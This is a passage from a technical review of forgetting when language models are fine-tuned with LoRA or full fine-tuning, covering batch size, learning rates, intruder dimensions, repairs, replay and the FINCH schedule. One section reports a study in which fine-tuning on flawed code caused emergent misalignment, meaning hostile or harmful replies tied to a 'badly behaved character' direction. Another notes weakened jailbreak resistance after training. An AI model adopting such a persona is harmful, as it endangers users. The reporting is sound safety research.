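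Both methods reached their best loss at small batch sizes, so someone who tunes the batch size may never notice the problem. It matters more in comparisons that use one large batch size for both methods. Biderman and colleagues used 192 examples per batch for the coding instructions and 768 for the mathematics problems, so some of what they attribute to low rank could be caused by large batches.

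Batch size can also reverse the ranking of different versions of LoRA. *Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared plain LoRA with two variants, PiSSA and MiLoRA. PiSSA starts $A$ and $B$ from the strongest directions of the original weight matrix, and MiLoRA starts them from the weakest. Although these approaches are opposites, the papers that introduced them both reported improvements on what seemed to be the same tests.

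Lee and Lee trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch on 100,000 MetaMathQA problems at nine batch sizes, tuning the learning rate at each. MiLoRA did better with small batches and PiSSA with large ones, and each variant's original paper had used batch sizes that favoured it. Plain LoRA at its best batch size beat both. Changing the batch size moved accuracy on GSM8K by more than ten points, even with the learning rate retuned.

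Part of this effect comes from the number of steps. When Lee and Lee gave every run 200 steps instead of one epoch, larger batches did better up to a point because they processed more data. With one epoch, the best batch size was similar at ranks from 32 to 256 and for models with 7 and 13 billion weights. It depended mainly on the amount of data, and with up to 200,000 examples, LoRA could use larger batches without losing accuracy. Lee and Lee therefore suggest finding the batch size with a small model at low rank, but on the full dataset.

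They support this by calculating McCandlish and colleagues' noise scale. In a simplified model with $N$ examples, they find

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}] = \frac{rN}{r-2}$$

This is $1.07N$ at rank 32 and $1.01N$ at rank 256, so rank makes almost no difference in the simplified model. However, that model's labels are random and unrelated to the inputs, so there is nothing to learn, and the average gradient is entirely sampling noise, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The experiments are therefore a better reason to accept the advice than the formula is.

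Neither study of batch size measured forgetting, but their results affect how to compare it between LoRA and full fine-tuning. If LoRA learns less at a large batch size, it will also tend to forget less when both methods get equal training. Training LoRA for longer until it catches up may increase its forgetting.

### When the learning rate is chosen for retention

In most of these experiments, LoRA's advantage comes from comparing it with full fine-tuning at a learning rate chosen for the new task. Full fine-tuning can also forget much less at a lower learning rate, so LoRA and a low learning rate may be two ways to get the same benefit.

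*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) comes close to testing this. The paper proposes a new learning-rate schedule and also reports results for LoRA and for full fine-tuning at two learning rates: the one that did best on the new task, and the highest one that kept average forgetting below two points on validation data. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks: learning facts about 200 invented authors, learning undergraduate chemistry, and following instructions in Galician. They measured forgetting with two tests of common sense, one of general knowledge and one of instruction following.

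Gains and forgetting are given in points. For Galician, the gain is the fine-tuned model's win rate against the original model, counting ties as half a win, minus 50%.

| Task and model | Full, rate chosen for gain: gain | Forgetting | LoRA: gain | Forgetting | Full, rate chosen for retention: gain | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, Qwen | 30.0 | 9.6 | 28.8 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 1.5 |
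| Invented authors, Llama | 30.5 | 9.0 | 29.2 | 5.3 | 16.7 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry, Qwen | 33.3 | 10.9 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 27.5 | −0.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama | 17.5 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 13.4 | 0.1 |
| Galician, Qwen | 39.0 | 14.3 | 40.5 | 13.4 | 27.5 | 0.7 |
| Galician, Llama | 47.0 | 8.5 | 47.0 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 1.8 |

LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at its best learning rate for gain in all six cases, but it still lost 6.1 points on average, compared with 10.3. Some losses were much larger than these averages. After Galician training, Qwen's instruction following fell by 45.6 points with LoRA and 25.1 with full fine-tuning, while its general knowledge fell by 2.1 points with LoRA and 10.4 with full fine-tuning.

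Results on reliability, which the paper reports only for Qwen, were also mixed. Qwen's preference for true statements over popular misconceptions fell more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning after training on the invented authors (16.4 points against 13.9) and on Galician (10.7 against 7.8), but less after training on chemistry. Its ability to spot a made-up answer fell less with LoRA on all three tasks.

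Other researchers treat the forgetting that remains under LoRA as a serious problem. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out that LoRA has no mechanism to keep its addition from interfering with what the original weights store. They use a sample of data resembling the old tasks to estimate how sharply the old loss curves as each entry of $A$ and $B$ changes, then penalise movement in the sensitive entries more heavily during fine-tuning. On a Llama model trained for mathematics, this balanced learning and forgetting better than the other methods they tried, so plain LoRA had forgotten more than the new task required.

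In every row of the table, lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning reduced forgetting more than switching to LoRA did. It also usually produced a smaller gain than LoRA, and for the invented authors the gain was more than 12 points smaller. Chemistry with Qwen was the only case where full fine-tuning at the lower rate led to both less forgetting and a larger gain. Every chemistry score is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests that the test had 120 questions. If so, the five-point difference in gain is only six questions and could easily be chance.

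The comparison is also unequal because the researchers did not tune LoRA for retention. They tried learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, $2 \times 10^{-3}$, $2 \times 10^{-2}$ and $2 \times 10^{-1}$, and kept whichever did best on the new task. By the tenfold rule, the lowest of these corresponds to full fine-tuning at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the next lowest to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is above the range they tried for full fine-tuning ($5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$). LoRA at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ might have forgotten much less.

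The table also leaves out full fine-tuning at rates between the two it lists. Those runs might match LoRA's gain with equal or less forgetting, since Joshi and colleagues found that accepting a slightly smaller gain can prevent much of the damage. Some of them may already exist, because the search for full fine-tuning covered six rates. Plotting forgetting against gain for full fine-tuning at all six rates, alongside LoRA runs from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, would show whether LoRA still forgets less at the same gain.

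## Is LoRA's interference with old abilities simpler?

Even where LoRA forgets as much as full fine-tuning, the damage might be simpler in form and so easier to find and repair. It is simpler within a single weight matrix, because the update's rank limits how it can act. But it may not be simpler across the whole model, where hundreds of these updates act one after another. Researchers have to test whether the damage is easier to undo, and experiments have so far undone part of it.

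### What an update does to an old input

Suppose that an old input, such as a question the model used to answer correctly, reaches a layer as the vector $h$. If fine-tuning changes the layer's weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W h$. This change is the interference for that input at that layer. For LoRA it equals

$$\Delta W\, h = \frac{\alpha}{r} \sum_{k=1}^{r} b_k\, (a_k \cdot h)$$

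where $a_k$ is the $k$th row of $A$ and $b_k$ is the $k$th column of $B$. The interference therefore depends on only $r$ measurements of the input, the dot products $a_k \cdot h$, and lies in at most $r$ output directions. If all the measurements are zero, the input passes through unchanged.

For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs whose original matrix leaves every vector as it is. A rank-1 update with $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 3)$, and a scaling factor of 1, has these effects:

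| Input | Measurement $a \cdot h$ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task: $(1, 0)$ | 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 3)$ |
| Old input: $(0, 2)$ | 0 | $(0, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ |
| Old input: $(2, 1)$ | 2 | $(2, 1)$ | $(2, 7)$ |

One old input is untouched. The other shifts twice as far as the new-task input for which training made the update.

*SPACE-LoRA* (2026) uses the same definition for a fixed input and warns that changes in earlier layers may also alter the input itself. If they change $h$ by $\delta$, the layer's output changes by

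$$\Delta W\, h + (W + \Delta W)\,\delta$$

The original matrix $W$ appears in the second term, so the total change can leave the $r$ directions of the layer's own update.

### Simple does not mean small

If a thousand old inputs all have a component along $a$, a rank-1 update shifts all of their outputs along the same line. A low rank therefore limits how many directions the update can affect, but it doesn't limit how much damage the update does.

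Two changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be the same size, measured by the square root of the sum of their squared entries, and still affect inputs differently. If both have size 1, a change that acts equally in all directions shifts every input of length 1 by 1/64. A rank-1 change with input direction $a$ shifts an input of length 1 along $a$ by 1 and does not shift inputs perpendicular to $a$. For randomly oriented inputs of length 1, the root-mean-square shift is 1/64 in both cases, but the rank-1 change concentrates it on fewer inputs.

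Real inputs and trained updates are not randomly oriented. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) examined LoRA updates to the value matrices of Qwen3-0.6B, which determine what information tokens pass to one another. The updates overlapped more than chance would predict with the input direction that each original matrix amplifies most, and at ranks 8 and 32 the overlap grew during training. Old inputs probably rely heavily on that direction, so a low-rank update that uses it could affect many of them.

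### The rank of full fine-tuning changes

Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 terms, called its singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The directions $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_i$. The rank is the number of terms with a nonzero $\sigma_i$. Many of these terms can be negligible, so Biderman and colleagues counted how many of the strongest terms are needed to reach 90% of the sum of squared singular values.

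They applied this count to the changes that full fine-tuning on Python code made to Llama 2 7B. After 250 million tokens, the earliest point they examined, the number of terms needed was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank. It rose with further training. It was higher in the feed-forward parts of the network than in attention, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle.

Full fine-tuning therefore interferes in many more directions per layer than LoRA can, at least in this kind of training, though it may not need all of them to learn the task. Biderman and colleagues note that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives similar singular values, and that their result does not rule out low-rank solutions. They analysed only long training on plain text, so a short run on questions and answers might produce lower-rank changes.

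For some tasks, LoRA with a very low rank achieves most of the gain from full fine-tuning. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. On three tests of mathematics and science, rank-1 LoRA achieved 73% to 90% of full fine-tuning's gain. On competition mathematics, for example, LoRA raised accuracy from 23% to 50%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 60%.

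### Intruder dimensions

A LoRA update has few directions, but some of them can become among the strongest in the whole matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues look for these intruder dimensions as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of the original and the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually the top ten.
3. Compare each of them with every output direction of the original matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
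4. Count a direction as an intruder if even its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold.

A direction can fail this test without being wholly new. For example, an equal mixture of 100 original directions has a similarity of only 0.1 with each of them. *VeFA* (2025) therefore proposes a definition based on the space that the original directions span together, leaving out those with negligible singular values. A mixture of the remaining directions lies inside that space, so it doesn't count as new. For forgetting, whether a direction counts as new matters less than whether it changes the outputs for old inputs.

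Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Llama 2 7B at LoRA ranks up to 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning. A mathematics model trained with LoRA at rank 2,048 had none either. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain this by the strength of an update's largest term. Assuming that the update's directions are random relative to the original ones, they use the singular values of $W$ to calculate a critical strength $\bar\theta$ for each layer. They then ask by what factor $s$ someone would have to multiply the finished update for an intruder to appear:

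$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{(\alpha/r)\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

Here $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of $BA$. If $s^*$ is below 1, the update as trained should already have produced an intruder.

Suppose, for illustration, that the critical strength is 1.5 and the update has size 8. If the update has rank 16, its strongest term has a strength of at least $8/\sqrt{16} = 2$, which is enough for an intruder. If full fine-tuning spreads a change of the same size evenly over 1,600 directions, each has a strength of 0.2, well below the critical strength.

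Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 LoRA updates to seven models. It predicted the threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of cases. That figure alone is weak evidence, because guessing the median measured threshold for every layer of an update did equally well. Unlike that guess, the formula needs no measured thresholds and distinguishes between layers. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time.

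LoRA also does not always produce intruders. At rank 256, they appeared in 91% of the layers of a Mistral model, 8% to 17% of the layers of Qwen and Llama models, and none of the layers of OLMo 2.

Higher learning rates produce more intruders. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa at rank 8, the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text rose together across learning rates and epochs, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For Llama 2 the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task in either model.

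The effect of $\alpha$ is less obvious. When $\alpha$ was fixed at 8, intruders appeared at every rank, but when $\alpha$ was twice the rank, they became rarer at high ranks. The learning rate may be the reason, because Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate constant across ranks. If they did this for both settings of $\alpha$, the learning rate at rank 64 was 16 times as high with $\alpha = 8$ as with $\alpha = 128$. The first change to the full matrix would be about equally large in both cases, but $A$ would move 16 times as fast. Its rows could then line up and concentrate the update in a few strong terms. Two other results fit this explanation. The updates with $\alpha = 8$ had a lower effective rank, and intruders became much rarer when the researchers froze $A$ and trained only $B$.

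### From one layer to the whole model

Low-rank updates to individual matrices can still change a model's answers in complicated ways. Rank-1 LoRA makes the simplest possible update to a matrix, but Ward and colleagues' model contains 448 such updates, one for each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers. For every token, the model computes one number per update, and most of these numbers depend on vectors that earlier updates have altered. The layers also contain nonlinear operations, so the combined effect need not be a sum of 448 fixed changes.

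Koubbi and colleagues study how small changes build up across layers in a simplified model of attention. Tokens move through the layers like particles and gather into clusters, and a shift in the clusters stands for forgetting. Each of $L$ layers moves the tokens by a step proportional to $1/L$. If every layer receives an independent random low-rank change of size $c$, the effects partly cancel, and the total is about

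$$\sqrt{L} \times \frac{c}{L} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{L}}$$

The clusters therefore stay in place while $c$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{L}$, and shift noticeably once $c$ is about $\sqrt{L}$. If the changes instead all push in one direction, they add up to $c$, so in a model with 100 layers they would have ten times the effect of random changes of equal size. Training may well produce such changes, since all the layers are adjusted for the same new task.

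Tests on Qwen3-0.6B partly support the simplified model. When Koubbi and colleagues added random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to its weights, the loss on old text rose sharply once the change exceeded a certain size, whatever the matrices' rank. With trained LoRA updates the rank did matter, which the simplified model does not explain. The disturbance also spread to earlier layers during training. The first layer whose internal representations had changed by more than 20% moved from about layer 28 to about layer 16.

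A low-rank update can also affect behaviour broadly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code and counted coherent replies that a second model judged harmful or hostile. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Such replies made up 10.4% of replies at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In the main comparison, full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%.

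Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the flawed code separately, so it strengthens an internal direction that already represents a badly behaved character, who would also write such code. On this account, limiting the rank broadens the side effects. Internal measurements support this, since rank-1 training moved the model's representations towards that direction and full fine-tuning moved them slightly away.

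However, the pattern is not general. It did not appear in the 7B and 14B versions of the model. When the 32B model was trained on openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning also produced harmful replies to about 22% of the unrelated questions. All the models belong to one family.

### Interference between successive adapters

Suppose a model learns one task with one adapter (a trained pair of LoRA matrices) and then a second task with another. The second adapter changes a layer's output for an old input $h$ by $(\alpha/r)\,B_2 A_2 h$. This interference is zero if every row of $A_2$ is perpendicular to the layer's input vectors from the first task and earlier layers leave those vectors unchanged.

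Some methods instead try to keep the gradients of the two tasks perpendicular, which gives weaker protection. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix has the form $g h^\top$, where $g$ says how the loss depends on the layer's output. The gradients of two examples are perpendicular if

$$(g_1 \cdot g_2)(h_1 \cdot h_2) = 0$$

This can hold even when the inputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are identical, if $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. A step on the second example then still changes the output for the first, but in a direction where the first loss initially has zero slope. Curvature can still cause forgetting.

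Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, measured the smallest angle between the gradients of successive tasks. In artificial tasks with controlled angles, forgetting increased as the gradients became closer to perpendicular, the opposite of what should happen if perpendicular gradients protected old tasks. In real image tasks, forgetting fell as the angle grew when Steele compared pairs of tasks, but rose with the angle in six of seven layers when he analysed the layers separately. A method that pushes adapters to be perpendicular gave no significant improvement over plain LoRA.

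Rank made little difference to forgetting in Steele's experiments with RoBERTa on five language tasks. Forgetting averaged 8.8 points at rank 4, 11.1 at rank 8 and 10.8 at rank 16. Each rank was run with only three seeds, and the standard deviation at rank 8 was 3.4 points. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained on six tasks, included ranks 1 and 2, and found that forgetting of earlier tasks was fastest at low ranks. The two studies use different tasks and ranks, so neither settles how rank affects interference between adapters.

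Steele found no forgetting when each task had its own adapter, as Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend. This arrangement requires the user to know which task each input belongs to. While the first adapter is in use, the model can also still lose abilities it had before that adapter was trained.

### Finding and removing the damage

Deleting an adapter restores the original model exactly, but also removes the new skill. A more useful repair would keep the skill and undo only the interference. Shuttleworth and colleagues attempted this by weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix. If that intruder has singular value $\sigma$ and directions $u$ and $v$, the repaired matrix is

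$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^\top$$

With $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, and with $\lambda = 0$ the intruder disappears. At half strength, $\lambda = 0.5$, the results for Llama 2 7B were:

| Training data | Rank | Relative change in new-task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Mathematics | 64 | −4.4% | −22.3% |
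| Mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |
| Code | 256 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

Forgetting here means the rise in loss on text resembling the pretraining data. When the researchers weakened original directions of similar strength instead of intruders, forgetting increased, so the benefit does not come from shrinking just any strong direction. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. But most of the forgetting remained in every row, and weakening the intruders sometimes had a noticeable downside. Loss on old text also does not measure whether the model regained its ability to write programs or follow instructions.

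Xie and Alanwar provide further evidence by comparing changes of equal size. Changing layers that their formula placed above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as changing layers below it. They also used the thresholds to limit the update's strength in each layer, which reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model they tested, without hurting performance on the new task. The calculation requires the original weights but no old data, which is a practical advantage over measuring old abilities after every run.

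Because LoRA trains few weights, some methods of preventing forgetting also require less computation. Sliwa and colleagues protect sensitive weights with a penalty that requires an estimate of the old loss's curvature. Estimating it for every weight in the model is often impractical, but for the LoRA weights alone the calculation fits on one graphics processor and needs only a small sample of data resembling the old tasks.

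It is harder to understand what an update does than to locate it. Ward and colleagues used a language model to label the text that activated each of their 448 measurements. The model classed 22% of them as having a single clear meaning, such as responding to the word "Wait". By these labels, the measurements were about as interpretable as ordinary neurons in the original model. Decomposing them into about 2,000 features raised the share with a single clear meaning to 62%. But attempts to steer the model along the LoRA directions were inconclusive, and noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal activation. The study examined what the update contributes to reasoning and did not examine which old abilities it disturbs.

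Removing a single direction can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction for the badly behaved character from a model trained on openly harmful data, and harmful replies fell from 21% to 10%. But when they used full fine-tuning to train a model on bad medical advice while pushing it away from that direction, harmful replies rose from about 24% to about 50%, apparently because the training produced the same behaviour in another way.

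None of these results shows that LoRA's damage is easier to repair than full fine-tuning's. Weakening intruder dimensions helps only models that have them, and other repairs may work for fully fine-tuned models. A fair test would train both kinds of model to the same accuracy on the new task, apply the best available repair to each, and compare how much of their old abilities they recover. The repairs tested should include scaling down the whole update, which works for either method and requires no knowledge of the update's structure.

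## Choosing settings for both learning and retention

Known repairs recover only part of what a model has forgotten, so it is better to prevent forgetting during training. The simplest way is to lower the learning rate, but the model may then learn too little.

### When a low rate learns too little

A learning rate small enough to limit forgetting can also greatly reduce learning when the new task consists of unfamiliar facts. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, ordinary SFT on facts about 200 invented authors raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 53.5% to 83.5%. A small fixed learning rate kept forgetting low but raised accuracy only to 65.8%, about two-fifths of the gain from ordinary SFT.

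Training for a third epoch did not make up for a low learning rate in Joshi and colleagues' Science runs. The extra epoch raised the gain slightly and hardly changed retention, but the low-rate runs still learned less than two-epoch runs at higher rates.

However, a third epoch adds only 50% more steps, which may be far too few. In the low-rate region that Marek and colleagues identified, the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If the same held for Science, lowering the rate from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-5}$ would require six epochs instead of two, and a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ would require twelve. The MedCalc runs show that 20 epochs at a very low rate can work. But long runs take more compute, and with a small dataset the model may start to memorise its training answers. In the experiment with invented authors, the small rate still fell well short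 even though runs could last up to five epochs.

### Selecting for gain and retention together

Joshi and colleagues propose retention-aware selection, which keeps ordinary SFT and changes only how developers choose the settings. Let $\lambda$ stand for a combination of learning rate and batch size, $G(\lambda)$ for its new-task gain and $F(\lambda)$ for its forgetting, both measured on validation questions. Their main rule, called the balance rule here, picks the largest difference:

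$$\lambda^\star = \arg\max_\lambda\; \left[G(\lambda) - F(\lambda)\right]$$

The alternative is a budget rule, which sets the most forgetting a developer will accept, $\epsilon$, and picks the largest gain within that limit:

$$\lambda^\star_\epsilon = \arg\max_\lambda\; G(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\lambda) \leq \epsilon$$

For SFT on Qwen2.5-7B, the two rules gave these results in percentage points:

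| Task | Balance rule: gain | Balance rule: forgetting | Gain with a budget of 2 | Gain with a budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| ToolUse | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| MBE | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

On Science, the setting with the highest gain scored 2.2 points higher on chemistry than the setting with the best balance, but lost 7.1 more points of prior capabilities. It is the better choice only for someone who values a point of chemistry more than three times as much as a point of prior capabilities. On ToolUse and MBE, the setting with the highest gain also had the best balance, so checking retention did not change the choice. A developer cannot know whether the two settings differ without measuring forgetting.

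The rules lead to very different choices on MBE. The balance rule allows almost ten points of forgetting because the gain is more than twice as large. That might suit a tool used only for bar-exam questions, but a general assistant would need the budget rule and would learn much less law as a result.

Both rules use an average over nine categories, so a nine-point fall in one category lowers the average by only one point. MBE training at the setting with the best balance lowered the model's score for resisting jailbreaks from 21.5% to 10.7% and its score for handling harmful prompts from 77.2% to 65.2%. Developers who care about a particular ability should set a separate limit on how far its score can fall.

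Small validation sets also make the choice of settings less reliable. The Science validation set has 100 questions, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Comparing settings on the same questions and averaging over three seeds, as Joshi and colleagues did, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Testing fewer settings

Testing nine categories after every run takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues found that scores in most categories rose and fell together across settings, which suggested that a few categories could stand in for all nine. On Science, 23 of the 84 possible sets of three categories led to the same settings as the full suite, both for SFT and for a second training method.

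From these 23, the researchers chose general knowledge, mathematics and harmful-prompt refusal. This set also led to the same settings as the full suite on ToolUse and MBE, while cutting the number of validation questions from 3,273 to 1,303. All 23 sets led to settings whose gain minus forgetting was within 1.4 points of the best. But 61 of the 84 sets failed the original check on Science, so a developer should not pick three tests at random. The method requires one full sweep to find a suitable set, and it can miss damage to abilities that the original suite does not cover.

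Joshi and colleagues also propose a search that trains fewer models:

1. At the smallest batch size, test the middle learning rate on the list.
2. If forgetting exceeds two points, test the middle of the remaining lower rates. Otherwise, test the middle of the remaining higher ones. Continue until no rates remain.
3. Take the tested setting with the largest gain minus forgetting and try its learning rate at the next larger batch size. If the balance improves, search the learning rates again at that batch size. If not, stop.

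With seven learning rates, the search at one batch size takes three tests. The larger batch did not improve the balance on any task, so the search ended after four settings instead of 21.

The search's regret is the best balance among all 21 settings minus the balance of the setting it finds. The regret was zero on Science and ToolUse and 2.7 points on MBE. The search missed the best MBE setting because of the two-point limit on forgetting. It starts at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and would have tested the best MBE rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, next if it had moved up. It must have moved down because forgetting already exceeded two points. A developer willing to accept more forgetting should raise the limit. Joshi and colleagues tested the search on runs they had already completed, so its performance on new tasks is uncertain.

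### A learning rate that follows the loss

Retention-aware selection can only choose among the runs available. In the experiment with invented authors, neither of the two reported fixed learning rates gave a high gain with little forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes a schedule called FINCH, which keeps the learning rate low while the new-task loss is high and raises it as the loss falls.

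The argument for FINCH begins with a limit on how much one step of plain SGD can raise the old loss:

$$\text{rise in old loss} \;\leq\; C_1\, \eta_k \sqrt{L_k} + C_2\, \eta_k^2 L_k$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $L_k$ is the new-task loss on that batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The proof combines two bounds. First, a small step changes an old prediction by an amount at most roughly proportional to the step's length, which for SGD is the learning rate times the gradient's length. Second, the gradient shrinks as the model's predictions approach the targets, and its length is at most a constant times the square root of the loss. The proof assumes that inputs and weights stay within fixed limits and that the network's nonlinear functions have bounded first and second derivatives.

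To keep the first term constant, FINCH makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss:

$$\eta_k = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}_k + \varepsilon}},\; 5 \times 10^{-5}\right)$$

$\bar{L}_k$ is a running average of the loss that keeps 90% of its previous value at each step, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\eta_{\text{base}}$ is $10^{-5}$, the learning rate is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ at a loss of 4 and $10^{-5}$ at a loss of 1. The product $\eta\sqrt{L}$ is $10^{-5}$ in both cases, whereas with a fixed learning rate of $10^{-5}$ the product would be twice as large at the higher loss as at the lower one. FINCH reaches its maximum learning rate when the loss falls to 0.04.

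The bound does not fully explain why the schedule works, because it is only a ceiling and is loose when the loss is high. For a single token, a loss of 4 means the model gives the correct token a probability of 1.8%, and a loss of 1 means 37%. The gap between prediction and target is only about 1.6 times as large in the first case, while the square-root rule would make it twice as large.

More importantly, the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which largely ignores the overall size of the gradient, so a high loss does not produce longer steps in the way the proof describes. In an experiment with invented authors, cutting the maximum gradient length from 1 to 0.01 reduced forgetting in Qwen only from 9.6 to 8.3 points, which fits this objection.

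FINCH may work mainly because it starts slowly. In other experiments, much of the forgetting and feature drift happened early in training, when FINCH takes short steps. Because FINCH averages the loss, a single difficult batch barely changes the learning rate. If the average is 1 and the next batch has a loss of 4, the rate falls by only 12%. The competing methods all used a short warmup followed by a falling learning rate. Comparing FINCH with a schedule that rises slowly on a fixed timetable would show whether tracking the loss matters.

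The results are still impressive. This table compares FINCH with the small fixed rate, in points:

| Task and model | Small fixed rate: gain | Forgetting | FINCH: gain | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, Qwen3-4B | 12.3 | 1.5 | 29.8 | −0.1 |
| Invented authors, Llama 3 8B | 16.7 | 1.4 | 31.5 | 1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 27.5 | −0.6 | 35.8 | 1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama 3 8B | 13.4 | 0.1 | 18.4 | −1.7 |
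| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 27.5 | 0.7 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| Galician, Llama 3 8B | 44.0 | 1.8 | 48.5 | 0.5 |

Compared with ordinary SFT, FINCH reduced total forgetting by 93% and the small fixed learning rate reduced it by 92%. But FINCH learned more than the small rate did, with an average gain of 34 points compared with about 24. Ordinary SFT gained 33 points.

The 93% figure also depends on tuning. The researchers chose settings for ordinary SFT and most other baselines by new-task score alone. The small fixed rate was the only baseline they tuned for retention. The paper mentions a grid search for FINCH's base rate but gives no selection criterion. A fairer comparison would choose settings for both schedules by the same rule, one that accounts for retention.

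Such a comparison might show little difference on chemistry. Joshi and colleagues' best-balanced Science run, which used the same collection of questions with an ordinary schedule, did about as well as FINCH did with Qwen3-4B. The two results are only roughly comparable because the models and the tests of old abilities differ. The evidence for FINCH is strongest on the invented authors, where it matched ordinary SFT's gain with almost no forgetting.

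FINCH also reduced some losses in reliability. After Qwen learned about the authors, its preference for true statements over popular misconceptions fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with ordinary SFT. Its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct under both methods, but less so with FINCH. After chemistry training, stated confidence worsened as a guide slightly more with FINCH than with SFT.

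### Replaying old text

Replay, which mixes pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, needs little of that text when the learning rate is moderate. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights for 12,000 steps, at a thirtieth of the peak pretraining learning rate. Replacing 1% of the fine-tuning data with pretraining text prevented most forgetting, with almost no loss of performance on the new task.

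They summarise the results with a formula for the rise in pretraining loss:

$$\text{forgetting} = A\,\frac{D^\beta}{\left((1 + Bp)\,N\right)^\alpha} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $p$ the share of pretraining text. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each subject. Replay has the same effect in this formula as making the model larger. For computer code, $B$ is about 1,500, so setting $p$ to 1% is equivalent to making the model 16 times as large. With the fitted $\alpha$ of 0.61, this reduces the first term by about 82%. For Wikipedia, the reduction is only about half.

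When the pretraining text is unavailable, a model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct nothing but the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling web pages and computer programs. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while minimising

$$L_{\text{new}} + w\, D\left(\pi_{\text{original}} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}\right)$$

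The second term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on the replayed text have moved from the original model's, and $w$ sets its weight. Training with this term almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from another model's public training data. Ordinary next-token training on the other model's data increased forgetting, perhaps because it taught the model yet another kind of text.

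On text that the model generated itself, ordinary next-token training and the penalty have the same gradient on average. The penalty's gradient is less noisy, though, because it uses the probabilities of all possible tokens rather than only the token the model sampled. Marek and colleagues think this explains why the penalty gave better results with small batches. They measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests, which often miss damage to written answers.

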